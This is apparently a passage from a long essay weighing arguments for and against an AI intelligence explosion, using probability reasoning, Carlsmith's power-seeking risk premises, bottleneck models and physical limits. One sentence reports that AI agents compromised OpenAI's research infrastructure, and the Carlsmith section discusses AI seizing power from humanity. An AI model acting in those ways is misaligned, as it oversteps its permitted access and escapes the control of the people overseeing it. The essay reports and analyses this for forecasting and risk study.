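Defenders of the rule can reply that she first became aware of a possibility, which left the ratio unchanged, and then learned something from it, which changed the ratio in the ordinary way. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) makes the related point that people's beliefs after a discovery can reflect both kinds of change at once. Steele and Stefánsson find the two-stage account artificial, because she has no separate piece of evidence to learn in the second stage.

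Others have modified the theory. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out possibilities a person used to take seriously. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also splits the process in two, but holds that people need a theory of how their picture of the possibilities changes before they can say how their probabilities should change in response. Schipper (2025) considers someone who is not quite certain of her prior and may replace it when a new idea comes along.

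For small discoveries, the disagreement makes little practical difference. A forecaster who hears about an unexpected way to make training 10% cheaper can keep the ratios between her other probabilities the same. A new paradigm would change how she compares almost everything else, so keeping the old ratios is hardest to justify in that case. She can't use any formula to work out today what she should believe after learning about one.

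A forecaster who cannot describe a future breakthrough can still expect one to come. Steele and Stefánsson note in *Beyond Uncertainty* that people often learn to recognise when they are likely to have missed something, even if they cannot predict what. They imagine a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to eat an invasive cactus, who considers whether the moth will eat the cactus but not whether it will eat native plants. The example is based on a real case in Australia in the 1920s. That moth destroyed the cactus without causing problems, but several other species introduced to control pests did serious harm. Anyone who knows this history should expect surprises from the next introduction.

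Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all is the right way to represent this expectation, because a person who cannot grasp the full range of possibilities may not be able to define "everything else" either. They concede that people do hold beliefs about vague and abstract claims. They also mention a proposal by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin to base the catch-all's probability on how often a person's awareness has fallen short in the past. If five of a forecaster's last 20 predictions about AI were decided by things she had not listed, she has a reason to reserve about a quarter of her probability for outcomes she has not listed. She cannot tell from her record whether the next surprise will speed up AI research or slow it down.

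## Whether unknown steps make the conclusion improbable

A critic who can't estimate the probability of any single missing discovery may still argue for low confidence from the number of steps involved. An intelligence explosion seems to need several things to go right, and even if each is fairly likely, all of them happening together may be unlikely.

Suppose sustained AI self-improvement requires five things: AI systems can find new ideas, enough good ideas remain to be found, each gain is large enough to make the next one possible, hardware does not run short, and developers let the process continue. If each has a 70% chance and they are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the chances of the others, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

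A defender can make the same event look likely by counting routes instead of steps. An intelligence explosion might come from incremental improvements, a steady flow of new ideas or a new paradigm. If each route has a 30% chance of working and the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.7³, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one works is about 66%.

Both calculations are correct, but independence is a poor assumption in each. AI systems that are good at finding ideas would probably also find ways to manage with less hardware, and their owners would have more reason to continue. If the first step has a 70% chance and each later one has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the total rises from 17% to 46%. The three routes are also linked, because all need AI that can do good research. If there is a 50% chance of such AI, and each route then has a 60%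 chance of working, each still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or 47%.

Dependence can also mean that progress on one step or route makes another less likely to succeed. Developers might be more likely to stop a process that was succeeding alarmingly well, and money spent on one route might leave less for another. The table shows how much the combined probabilities can change while the individual probabilities stay the same.

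| How the parts are related | All five steps (70% each) | At least one of three routes (30% each) |
|---|---|---|
| They exclude each other as far as possible | 0% | 90% |
| They are independent | 17% | 66% |
| They always happen together | 70% | 30% |

Whether an explosion depends on steps or routes is partly a matter of how one describes it. If it needs five steps, a single failure prevents it, but if it has three routes, all three must fail. Each side describes the problem so that its opponent's conclusion requires several things to all happen. A fuller description would include both steps and routes, because each route has its own steps and most steps can succeed in several ways. For example, many different ideas might complete the step "somebody finds a better way for machines to learn."

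### Burdensome details

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although a suspension that follows an invasion cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the **conjunction fallacy**. The invasion makes the story easier to believe because it supplies a cause, but it is also one more event that has to happen.

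Yudkowsky calls details added to a prediction **burdensome details**, since each needs its own evidence. They are a problem for accounts of an intelligence explosion that specify which company starts it, what its AI invents and how rivals respond. Each added detail may make the account more convincing to a reader even though it makes the account less probable.

For the objection from undiscovered ideas, this means that the claim "somebody will find a much better way for machines to learn by 2040" is at least as probable as any version that names the method. Leaving the discovery undescribed makes the forecast harder to test but no less likely to be true.

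### The multiple-stage fallacy

People can also take the warning too far. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage and a 2% chance of passing all six. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while betting markets gave 74%.

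Yudkowsky uses this case to explain what he calls the **multiple-stage fallacy**, in which someone splits an event into stages, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them to get a small number. He attributes it to three mistakes. People don't imagine how much they would have learned if the early stages had happened. (Anyone who had watched Trump pass four stages would know he was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought.) They treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages lowers the answer whatever the event is. If a forecaster splits an event with a 90% chance into ten stages, the stages have to average about 99% each, and giving each one 90% produces a total of only 35%. The reference page *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that readers who know about the conjunction fallacy may find these arguments especially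 persuasive.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is not a mistake in itself. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed success at the earlier stages, and that he knew of only one likely route to success. He wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. In the discussion that followed, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, said its top forecasters used the method all the time. Trump's nomination shows how a multi-stage estimate can go wrong, but one case, chosen after most of the stages had succeeded, can't show how often that happens.

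### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used this method to estimate the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The report relies less on recursive self-improvement than some earlier work did, so its result is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The critics' complaints about the method apply to either kind of estimate. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

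| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some AI systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
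| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss of humanity's potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable". His central figure moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and using low and high probabilities for the premises gave overall estimates from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He regarded the product of the premises' probabilities as a lower bound, because a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one premise were false. But he also suspected that the picture was too specific, and that such visions of the future are generally wrong.

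Nate Soares, whose own estimate was at least 77%, argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's 5% came largely from the number of premises. Someone trying to seem reasonably uncertain will drift towards 50% for each step, which gives about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Carlsmith had tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, but he admitted that this was a weak check because he was used to thinking in terms of six. When Soares tried both versions, he got 77% with three steps and 69% with six, even though he was watching for the effect.

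Soares also thought that survival should be treated as the outcome that requires several conditions to hold. For example, people might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If the chances of these were, say, 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity would have a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that people could well survive without meeting all three conditions, since a less competent research culture might still solve an easy problem. Soares's list therefore risks a mistake that Yudkowsky warns about, treating a helpful condition as a necessary one.

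Carlsmith argued that some predictions do need many separate things to happen. His example was winning the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, getting hit by lightning while being eaten by a shark. A forecaster has to judge how many separate conditions a claim contains. If one underlying cause would make several of them likely, that cause should itself be a premise. He accepted that he might have missed a link between two of his own premises, because a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage from AI may already be close to losing control.

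Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, criticises the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog for multiplying the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will cause human extinction or disempowerment. The blogger had said that his estimate for each stage took the earlier stages into account, and that people make errors in both directions. Multiplying many probabilities makes any outcome that requires every step look unlikely, and Harms shows how the same method could exaggerate the danger. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, it has only a 37% chance of surviving them all.

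Estimating the conclusion directly is no more reliable than estimating each premise. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. They range from AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to LeCun's view that it is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave 10% to 20% and said that anyone who offers such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". A list of premises at least lets people who disagree find out which premises they disagree about.

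Following Carlsmith's advice about common causes, a forecaster could use a shorter calculation to estimate the probability of an intelligence explosion. Most of the critic's five steps and all of the defender's three routes depend on whether AI becomes good at original research. She could give that a 50% chance, then give an explosion a 50% chance if AI does become good at research and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Her total is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 28%. All three numbers are open to dispute, but she is less likely to count the same uncertainty again for each step or route.

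### Thorstad and the burden of proof

Thorstad reaches low confidence in the claim without multiplying probabilities. He holds that such an extraordinary claim needs stronger evidence than its defenders have given. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and focuses on how fast they are supposed to improve after that.

Ordinary exponential growth would often be too slow for an intelligence explosion. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Many writers therefore propose hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with world population, which grew roughly hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century. A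 well-known 1960 paper extended that curve and got an infinite population in November 2026, but the actual population was about 8.3 billion.

Besides the growing difficulty of finding ideas, Thorstad gives three reasons to expect growth to slow. First, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous but the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Second, energy, materials and the laws of physics impose limits. Third, performance has not improved in proportion to computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, computing power grew exponentially while results improved at best linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

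Thorstad then examines two philosophical defences. David Chalmers argues that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Turing differed only slightly in intelligence from an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. He adds that Turing was unusually good at design, and that many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

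Bostrom argues that machines will improve quickly if a lot of effort goes into designing them and improving them is not very difficult. He suggests that the difficulty falls as systems improve, using an example in which roughly constant effort doubles their capability every 18 months, in line with the history of chips and software. But the effort behind chips rose eighteenfold. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might take AI all the way to superintelligence. Thorstad responds with the objection from undiscovered ideas, accepting that such an insight is possible but saying that, without evidence, the suggestion adds little to the original claim.

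Some of the replies appear below Harris's summary of the paper on an online forum. One commenter made the growth theorists' point that progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find. Another replied that the paper never treated diminishing returns as decisive. Anyone can overcome them in a model by assuming stronger growth, but that assumption needs evidence. A different commenter argued that AI's inputs are not separate bottlenecks, because developers who run short of data can use computing power to generate more. Someone else asked what evidence, short of an actual explosion, would satisfy Thorstad.

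Thorstad wrote in 2024 that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizons are a candidate, since evidence from 2026 shows them doubling about every 3.6 months. Thorstad could reply that task length doesn't measure intelligence, but his chess evidence also depends on the choice of scale. Each extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

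METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, so no bottleneck prevented a doubling. In Thorstad's example, however, progress could become ten times faster before the remaining tenth of the work limited any further speed-up. Google DeepMind's October report, which found no significant speed-up, gives him some support. He never denied that progress could accelerate for a while. His main claim is that acceleration will not last through many rounds of improvement, and neither Chalmers's example of Turing nor a year or two of data from one company can settle that.

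How much evidence would be enough depends on the starting probability. Bayes's theorem says that

odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true.

If the initial probability of an explosion is 1 in 1,000, evidence that is ten times more likely if one is coming than if not raises that probability to only about 1%. If the initial probability is 1 in 20, the same evidence raises it to 34%. Thorstad doesn't give an initial probability, and the right one would be much higher for the milder kind of explosion that Chan and colleagues describe.

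### Allowing for a bad argument

Even if every published defence of an intelligence explosion fails, one may still happen. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for this. Let *X* be the event and *A* the claim that an argument about it is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

An argument gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of the event if the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw optimistic. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would deserve retraction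 under close scrutiny, and many flawed papers never reach that point.

Suppose a reader thinks that an argument for an intelligence explosion has a 40% chance of being sound. She thinks an explosion is 90% likely if the argument is sound and 10% likely if it isn't, so her overall probability is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 42%. If Thorstad persuades her that the argument is certainly unsound, her probability falls to 10%. Further criticism of the same argument can't lower it below 10%, because that would require a reason to think an explosion unlikely in itself.

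Thorstad's growth obstacles are meant to provide a reason to think the conclusion improbable. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that no leading defence of a related claim, that AI agents with very different goals would all seek power, establishes it in a strong enough form to support fears of human disempowerment. This removes a reason to expect AI to seek power, but does not by itself make power-seeking unlikely.

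A confident case against an explosion needs the same correction. Suppose a critic's argument implies a 1% chance of an explosion. She thinks the argument is 80% likely to be sound, and she would put the chance of an explosion at 20% if it weren't. Her total is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 4.8%, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the possibility that her argument is unsound. Even if the argument implied that an explosion was impossible, her total would still be 4%. Similarly, to hold his 99.99% estimate, Yampolskiy has to believe that the chance his reasoning is flawed, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that case, is no more than one in 10,000. Ord and colleagues note that the correction matters most for such extreme figures and makes little difference to moderate ones when flaws are rare.

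They also distinguish between failures in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. In a forecast based on returns to research, the theory might be that progress depends on research effort, and the model might treat AI effort as equivalent to human effort. If the theory has a 90% chance of being adequate, the model 70% and the calculations 98%, the argument has about a 62% chance of being sound.

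P(*X* | not *A*) is the hardest number to choose because "the argument is unsound" covers many different failures. The catch-all hypothesis has no clear likelihood for much the same reason. If a case against an explosion fails because AI has found a way around the main bottleneck, an explosion becomes much more likely, but if the case fails because of an arithmetic slip, the probability may change very little.

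A second argument strengthens a case if it could still be right when the first is wrong. If each of Thorstad's four obstacles to growth had an independent 50% chance of failing to stop an explosion, all four would fail only about 6% of the time. But the case for these obstacles relies heavily on the history of technologies that people developed, so automated research might weaken several of them together. Thorstad replies that ideas get harder to find because of the nature of the problem, regardless of who is working on it. This reply defends the obstacle about finding ideas better than it defends the other three.

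## Unknown accelerators and unknown obstacles

A forecaster who has read about Thorstad's four obstacles and every proposed route to an intelligence explosion should still expect surprises, and she needs some idea of whether they will mostly speed up or slow down AI self-improvement. Yudkowsky gives a reason to think they would mostly speed it up, while economists who study automation and some AI researchers give reasons to think the opposite.

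### Choosing the good surprises

Yudkowsky makes his case in a short part of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* about "returns on unknown unknowns". He starts with an analogy he calls important but dangerous, comparing modern people with those of earlier centuries, as MIRI does. He adds that humans do things chimpanzees cannot begin to understand, although the two species have fairly similar brains. By this analogy, more thinking time or a better brain design might bring almost any ability within reach.

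Yudkowsky's main argument is that a rational agent can choose the good opportunities it discovers and ignore the bad ones. Undiscovered facts may include terrible opportunities as well as wonderful ones, so unknown unknowns "add generic variance", he writes, meaning that they widen the range of possible results in both directions. He imagines a financial contract that costs a penny and can lose a quadrillion dollars. A superintelligence would ignore it and look for something better.

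To see how much this choice could be worth, suppose the values of untried ideas follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. Someone who picks one idea at random gains nothing on average, but someone who tries ten and keeps the best gains about 1.5 standard deviations, and with 100 tries she gains about 2.5. Wider uncertainty helps her, because doubling the standard deviation doubles these gains. She can come out ahead even when most ideas are harmful. If the average idea set her back by one standard deviation, the best of ten would still leave her about half a standard deviation ahead.

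The model assumes that testing an idea takes few resources and gives an accurate result, and that dropping a bad idea does no harm. AI research only partly meets these conditions. If half of the variation in test results comes from luck, the idea with the best score is often not the best idea. In an extreme case, the agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval collected lucky scores from methods that barely worked.

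In his March 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes another difficulty. Copies of similar models draw on the same range of solutions, so adding more copies leads to a lot of repetition. The table shows the average gain, in standard deviations, from keeping the best-scoring idea.

| Ideas tried | Independent ideas, accurate test | Independent ideas, test half luck | Ideas correlated at 0.75, accurate test |
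|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

On these numbers, a thousand copies with strongly correlated ideas do about as well as ten independent searchers.

Some bad surprises also do damage before anyone can reject them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July the company discovered AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

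The normal distribution has no upper limit, so the model also assumes that there is always something better to find. The forum essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* objects to this assumption, complaining that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a "cornucopia" of novelty. If a paradigm has a ceiling, extra searching within it eventually yields little further improvement.

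Yudkowsky is also describing an agent that is already smarter than people. Until one exists, human researchers and current AI systems do the research, and they have been choosing the good surprises all along. Historical data on returns to research already include their lucky finds and the unexpected obstacles they met. A forecaster who extrapolates from those data and then adds extra progress for unknown accelerators counts the lucky finds twice. The data leave out only what the past could not contain, such as ideas that no human would have had, or obstacles that appear only when research moves much faster.

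### The speed of the slowest part

A project can't skip a necessary step because it turns out to be hard. Suppose a project has ten necessary steps, their speeds vary in the same way as the ideas in the model, and the project moves at the speed of the slowest step. That speed will on average be 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, or 2.5 below if there are 100 steps. Uncertainty therefore slows a project that needs every step to work, even though it helps a searcher who needs only one success.

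The computer architect Gene Amdahl described a related limit in 1967. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. A hundredfold speed-up of 90% of the work makes the whole job about 9 times faster. A hundredfold speed-up of half the work makes it only about 2 times faster.

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to chip design. If writing a candidate design takes 20% of the time, an AI system that writes 20 times as fast speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.235, and an infinitely fast one by 1.25. But according to the paper, real work does not happen in a strict sequence, and AI may speed up debugging and checking too.

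Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but a team that works faster may take on more. Suppose researchers spend one day in ten deciding what to try and nine running experiments. If the experiments become 100 times faster, they could finish the same project about 9 times sooner. They could instead keep working for ten days and run 100 times as many experiments, raising their total output about 90-fold. Gustafson's law describes this second case. *The Novelty Bottleneck* presents it as the counterpoint to Amdahl's law, but says that it applies to doing more routine work rather than more exploration. The extra experiments help much more if the next discovery needs many trials than if it needs a question that nobody has asked.

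Economists make a similar argument about whole economies. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026) find in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that past automation helped mainly by moving tasks from people, whose productivity grows slowly, to machines, whose productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster. On this account, the tasks that remain with people hold back the rest.

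*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI research. If the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks take up more and more of the cost of research and eventually determine how fast it proceeds. AI could then keep getting better at everything else while overall growth slowed.

### Bottlenecks that appear late

A step in developing a model can take too little time to notice until the other steps speed up. Suppose three steps take 90%, 9% and 1% of the time. If AI makes the first step a hundred times faster, the whole process becomes nine times faster, and the second step takes 83% of the remaining time. If AI then makes the second step a hundred times faster too, the process is 50 times faster than at the start. The third step, which originally took 1% of the time, now takes half of it, and someone listing the obstacles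 at the start could easily have left it out.

In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who doubt that explosive progress is near, give two examples of bottlenecks that were recognised late. Few people saw the importance of high-quality environments for reinforcement learning until developers began training models to reason at length. Companies did not realise how much energy infrastructure they would need to build until they were already investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres. Kapoor and Narayanan expect other bottlenecks that nobody has recognised because they are not blocking anything yet.

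Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim to know how serious the remaining bottlenecks will be. They say that if researchers can remove them easily, better AI should produce dramatic gains. If many are hard to remove, even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts suited to AI would increase the overall pace only a little. One bottleneck that may be hard to remove is the weakness that AI agents showed in Kapoor and Narayanan's study of open-ended research.

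Anthropic met an obstacle of this kind when Claude began writing most of its code. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, and human review had become a new bottleneck. Employees were also producing more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

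### The complexity brake and lossy self-improvement

Kapoor and Narayanan's examples show that new obstacles appear, but not that they get harder to overcome. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen gave a reason to expect increasing difficulty in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article he wrote with Mark Greaves. He argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more, and called this the **complexity brake**.

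AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out Allen's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, he argued, people would need a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or a way to create something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought reaching the necessary understanding by 2045 would take a massive acceleration in science, which he considered unlikely.

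Developers have since made most of their progress by building from scratch, training large neural networks without understanding in detail how the brain or the networks work. The difficulty of understanding intelligence has therefore held them back less than Allen expected. Lambert suggests that complexity can also slow engineering. In *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, April 2025), he notes that GPT-4 answered every question with a single set of weights (the numbers a network learns in training), while later versions of ChatGPT also needed search, code execution and memory. He argues that each change has a smaller effect as a system gains more layers.

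He also quotes a passage that supports Allen with patent data. Patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have declined since. This is weak evidence, because patent counts depend on the law and give major and minor inventions equal weight. Even if the brake is real, it prevents acceleration only if it keeps the returns to research below the threshold.

Lambert himself predicts **lossy self-improvement**. He thinks AI is already central to building better AI, but that friction will make progress look more like a straight line than an exponential. An explosion would require the loop to keep running without losing efficiency, and Lambert expects losses throughout. Agents are good at improving a single measure, whereas the best researchers get many ideas to work together. He says over 90% of the challenge in post-training a leading model is in the last 1–3% of performance.

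People also struggle to direct large numbers of agents. A researcher can keep three or four busy, and a few researchers can manage 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts that many could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Agents can give tasks to other agents, and OpenAI's researchers already use them this way, but Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem. He also thinks company leaders, who decide who gets computing power, are unlikely to give models billions of dollars' worth of it for experiments without human involvement.

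The evidence since March is mixed. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic fits a straight line poorly, while Google DeepMind's steady internal index fits one well. Lambert predicted that 2026 would "feel like a huge step", so a single acceleration doesn't refute him. He thinks the early part of any curve that later levels off feels like an exponential.

### Ways round an obstacle

A capable searcher can also look for ways round obstacles, so an unknown obstacle matters most when there is no other way to do the step it affects. In the earlier project with ten necessary steps, if researchers can try 100 independent ways of doing each step and keep the fastest, the slowest step's speed will typically be about 1.9 standard deviations above the original average. The project then gains from the uncertainty after all. But if one of the ten steps can be done in only one way, the project's expected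 speed falls back to about average.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, contrasts "weakest link" and "strongest link" views of research. Sceptics hold the "weakest link" view, in which research stops when one input runs short. Davidson thinks researchers have several routes to better AI, such as small experiments, better-designed experiments and better data, and that a shortage of computing power stops them only if it blocks every route.

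He compares the two views with a formula that economists use for production. If *L* is the amount of thinking that goes into research, *K* is the computing power and the two have equal weight, the speed of progress is

(½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ measures how well one can replace the other. When ρ is negative and computing power is fixed, even unlimited thinking can speed up progress only by a factor of 2^(1/|ρ|).

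| ρ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | about 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | no limit |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, with one estimate of −0.4 for American manufacturing. Davidson thinks AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0. Most of the estimates cover short periods, and over longer ones firms reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. If research depended on experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, progress should have slowed over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the number of such experiments fell.

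These are good reasons to distrust a figure taken from factories, but they don't establish a figure for AI. Davidson concedes that computing power may turn out to be a hard limit. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite this bottleneck at 10% to 40%. He defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without needing more hardware.

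Companies have already found partial ways round some obstacles. Anthropic now has Claude review proposed code, and estimates that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to this class of model fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved to other models and made up about 85% of the fall. This shows how quickly a company can redirect its computers, but not whether the replacement work was as useful.

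In a later essay on data, Forethought describes an obstacle that few earlier lists included. AI systems learned today's methods from millions of human explanations and examples. When AI invents a method to replace the Transformer, no such material will exist, so AI may do worse at research using its own inventions. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax" and expects it to slow progress but not stop it from accelerating, because each new paradigm would bring roughly the same handicap.

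The argument depends on that last assumption. If returns to research are 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before. Making every doubling take 50% longer delays them all, but each is still shorter than the last. If that handicap grew by more than about 12% with each doubling, however, the doublings would get longer. Someone who expects the complexity brake to affect self-improvement is in effect predicting that the handicap will grow.

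Other technologies offer some guidance about whether surprises will help or hinder. A forum commenter called davidconrad writes that in his experience of civil engineering and consumer products, unknown unknowns are mostly blockers. In computer chips and solar panels, he thinks they have been evenly balanced or have mostly helped. This fits the difference between weakest-link and strongest-link problems, since a bridge needs every part to work, while a laboratory can test many solar cells and keep the best. There was a similar split in the 2022 forecasting tournament, where the same people underestimated AI and overestimated machines that capture carbon dioxide. AI research has some of both kinds of problem, because researchers can test many small ideas but have to get everything in a large training run to work at once.

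### What physics allows and forbids

Known physics sets some limits that no searcher can get round. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a computer the size of a building cannot work like one very fast chip. Erasing a bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A machine that used 20 watts, like the brain, could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The brain is roughly estimated to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Even if each operation needed a thousand erasures, the limit would be about 7,000 times the brain's estimated rate.

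We can infer little about the next few rounds of self-improvement from limits that distant. Practical limits may come sooner. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden try to estimate how much progress a software explosion could produce before it ended. They give about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

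Nobody knows all the laws of physics, and Yudkowsky thinks future machines might exceed what current theory seems to allow. But he points out that an error somewhere in the theory does not make any particular error likely, and that "new discoveries need not deliver positive news". For example, nineteenth-century physicists did not know that nothing can travel faster than light, and Einstein's theory ruled out journeys that had seemed merely difficult.

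Yudkowsky sees evidence against some discoveries that nobody has made. If faster-than-light travel were possible, other civilisations would have had a chance to discover it, and the absence of visitors would be harder to explain. The lack of time travellers counts against time machines in the same way. This reasoning works only for discoveries that others could have made and used where we would see the results. It does not apply to better training methods, which could exist without anyone on Earth seeing a sign of them.

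### The complaint that nobody can refute the argument

Yudkowsky acknowledges that an appeal to unknown accelerators seems "impossible to defeat", which would make it insensitive to reality. He is tempted to reply that his policy proposals already allow for a superintelligence having ideas he has not, so they don't depend on resolving this problem. But he finds this reply unsympathetic to the other side, and admits that he does not know how people in a world without such surprises could find that out. He also denies that unknown unknowns make it certain that a machine slightly smarter than a human could take over the universe in five seconds.

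In a footnote, Yudkowsky predicts that critics will say the whole theory of an intelligence explosion depends on unknown unknowns, that nobody can therefore refute it, and that it must be false. He replies that his main case is meant to succeed without unknown unknowns, so he raises them only at the end of his argument.

Yudkowsky bases his main case on how much progress past investments in thinking have produced. He believes history, including the evolution of human intelligence, rules out most regular growth curves that would not lead to an intelligence explosion. He proposes that each side write down its growth curves, say which historical facts would contradict them, and then compare the curves that remain. A critic can challenge his case by finding a regular curve that fits the history and levels off. But a defender who answers Thorstad's obstacles by saying that the machine will find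 a way is using the argument that Yudkowsky set aside.

Critics can appeal to the unknown in the same way. When AI removes one bottleneck, they can point to the next, and if they can't see another, they can say that nobody has recognised it yet. Under Bayes's theorem, a result that is equally likely whether or not a claim is true leaves the odds of that claim unchanged. The claim that some bottleneck will appear is almost uninformative, because every process has a slowest step. A more specific claim, such as that human review will keep the overall speed-up below threefold until the end of 2027, can be tested.

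### Observations that would count against each side

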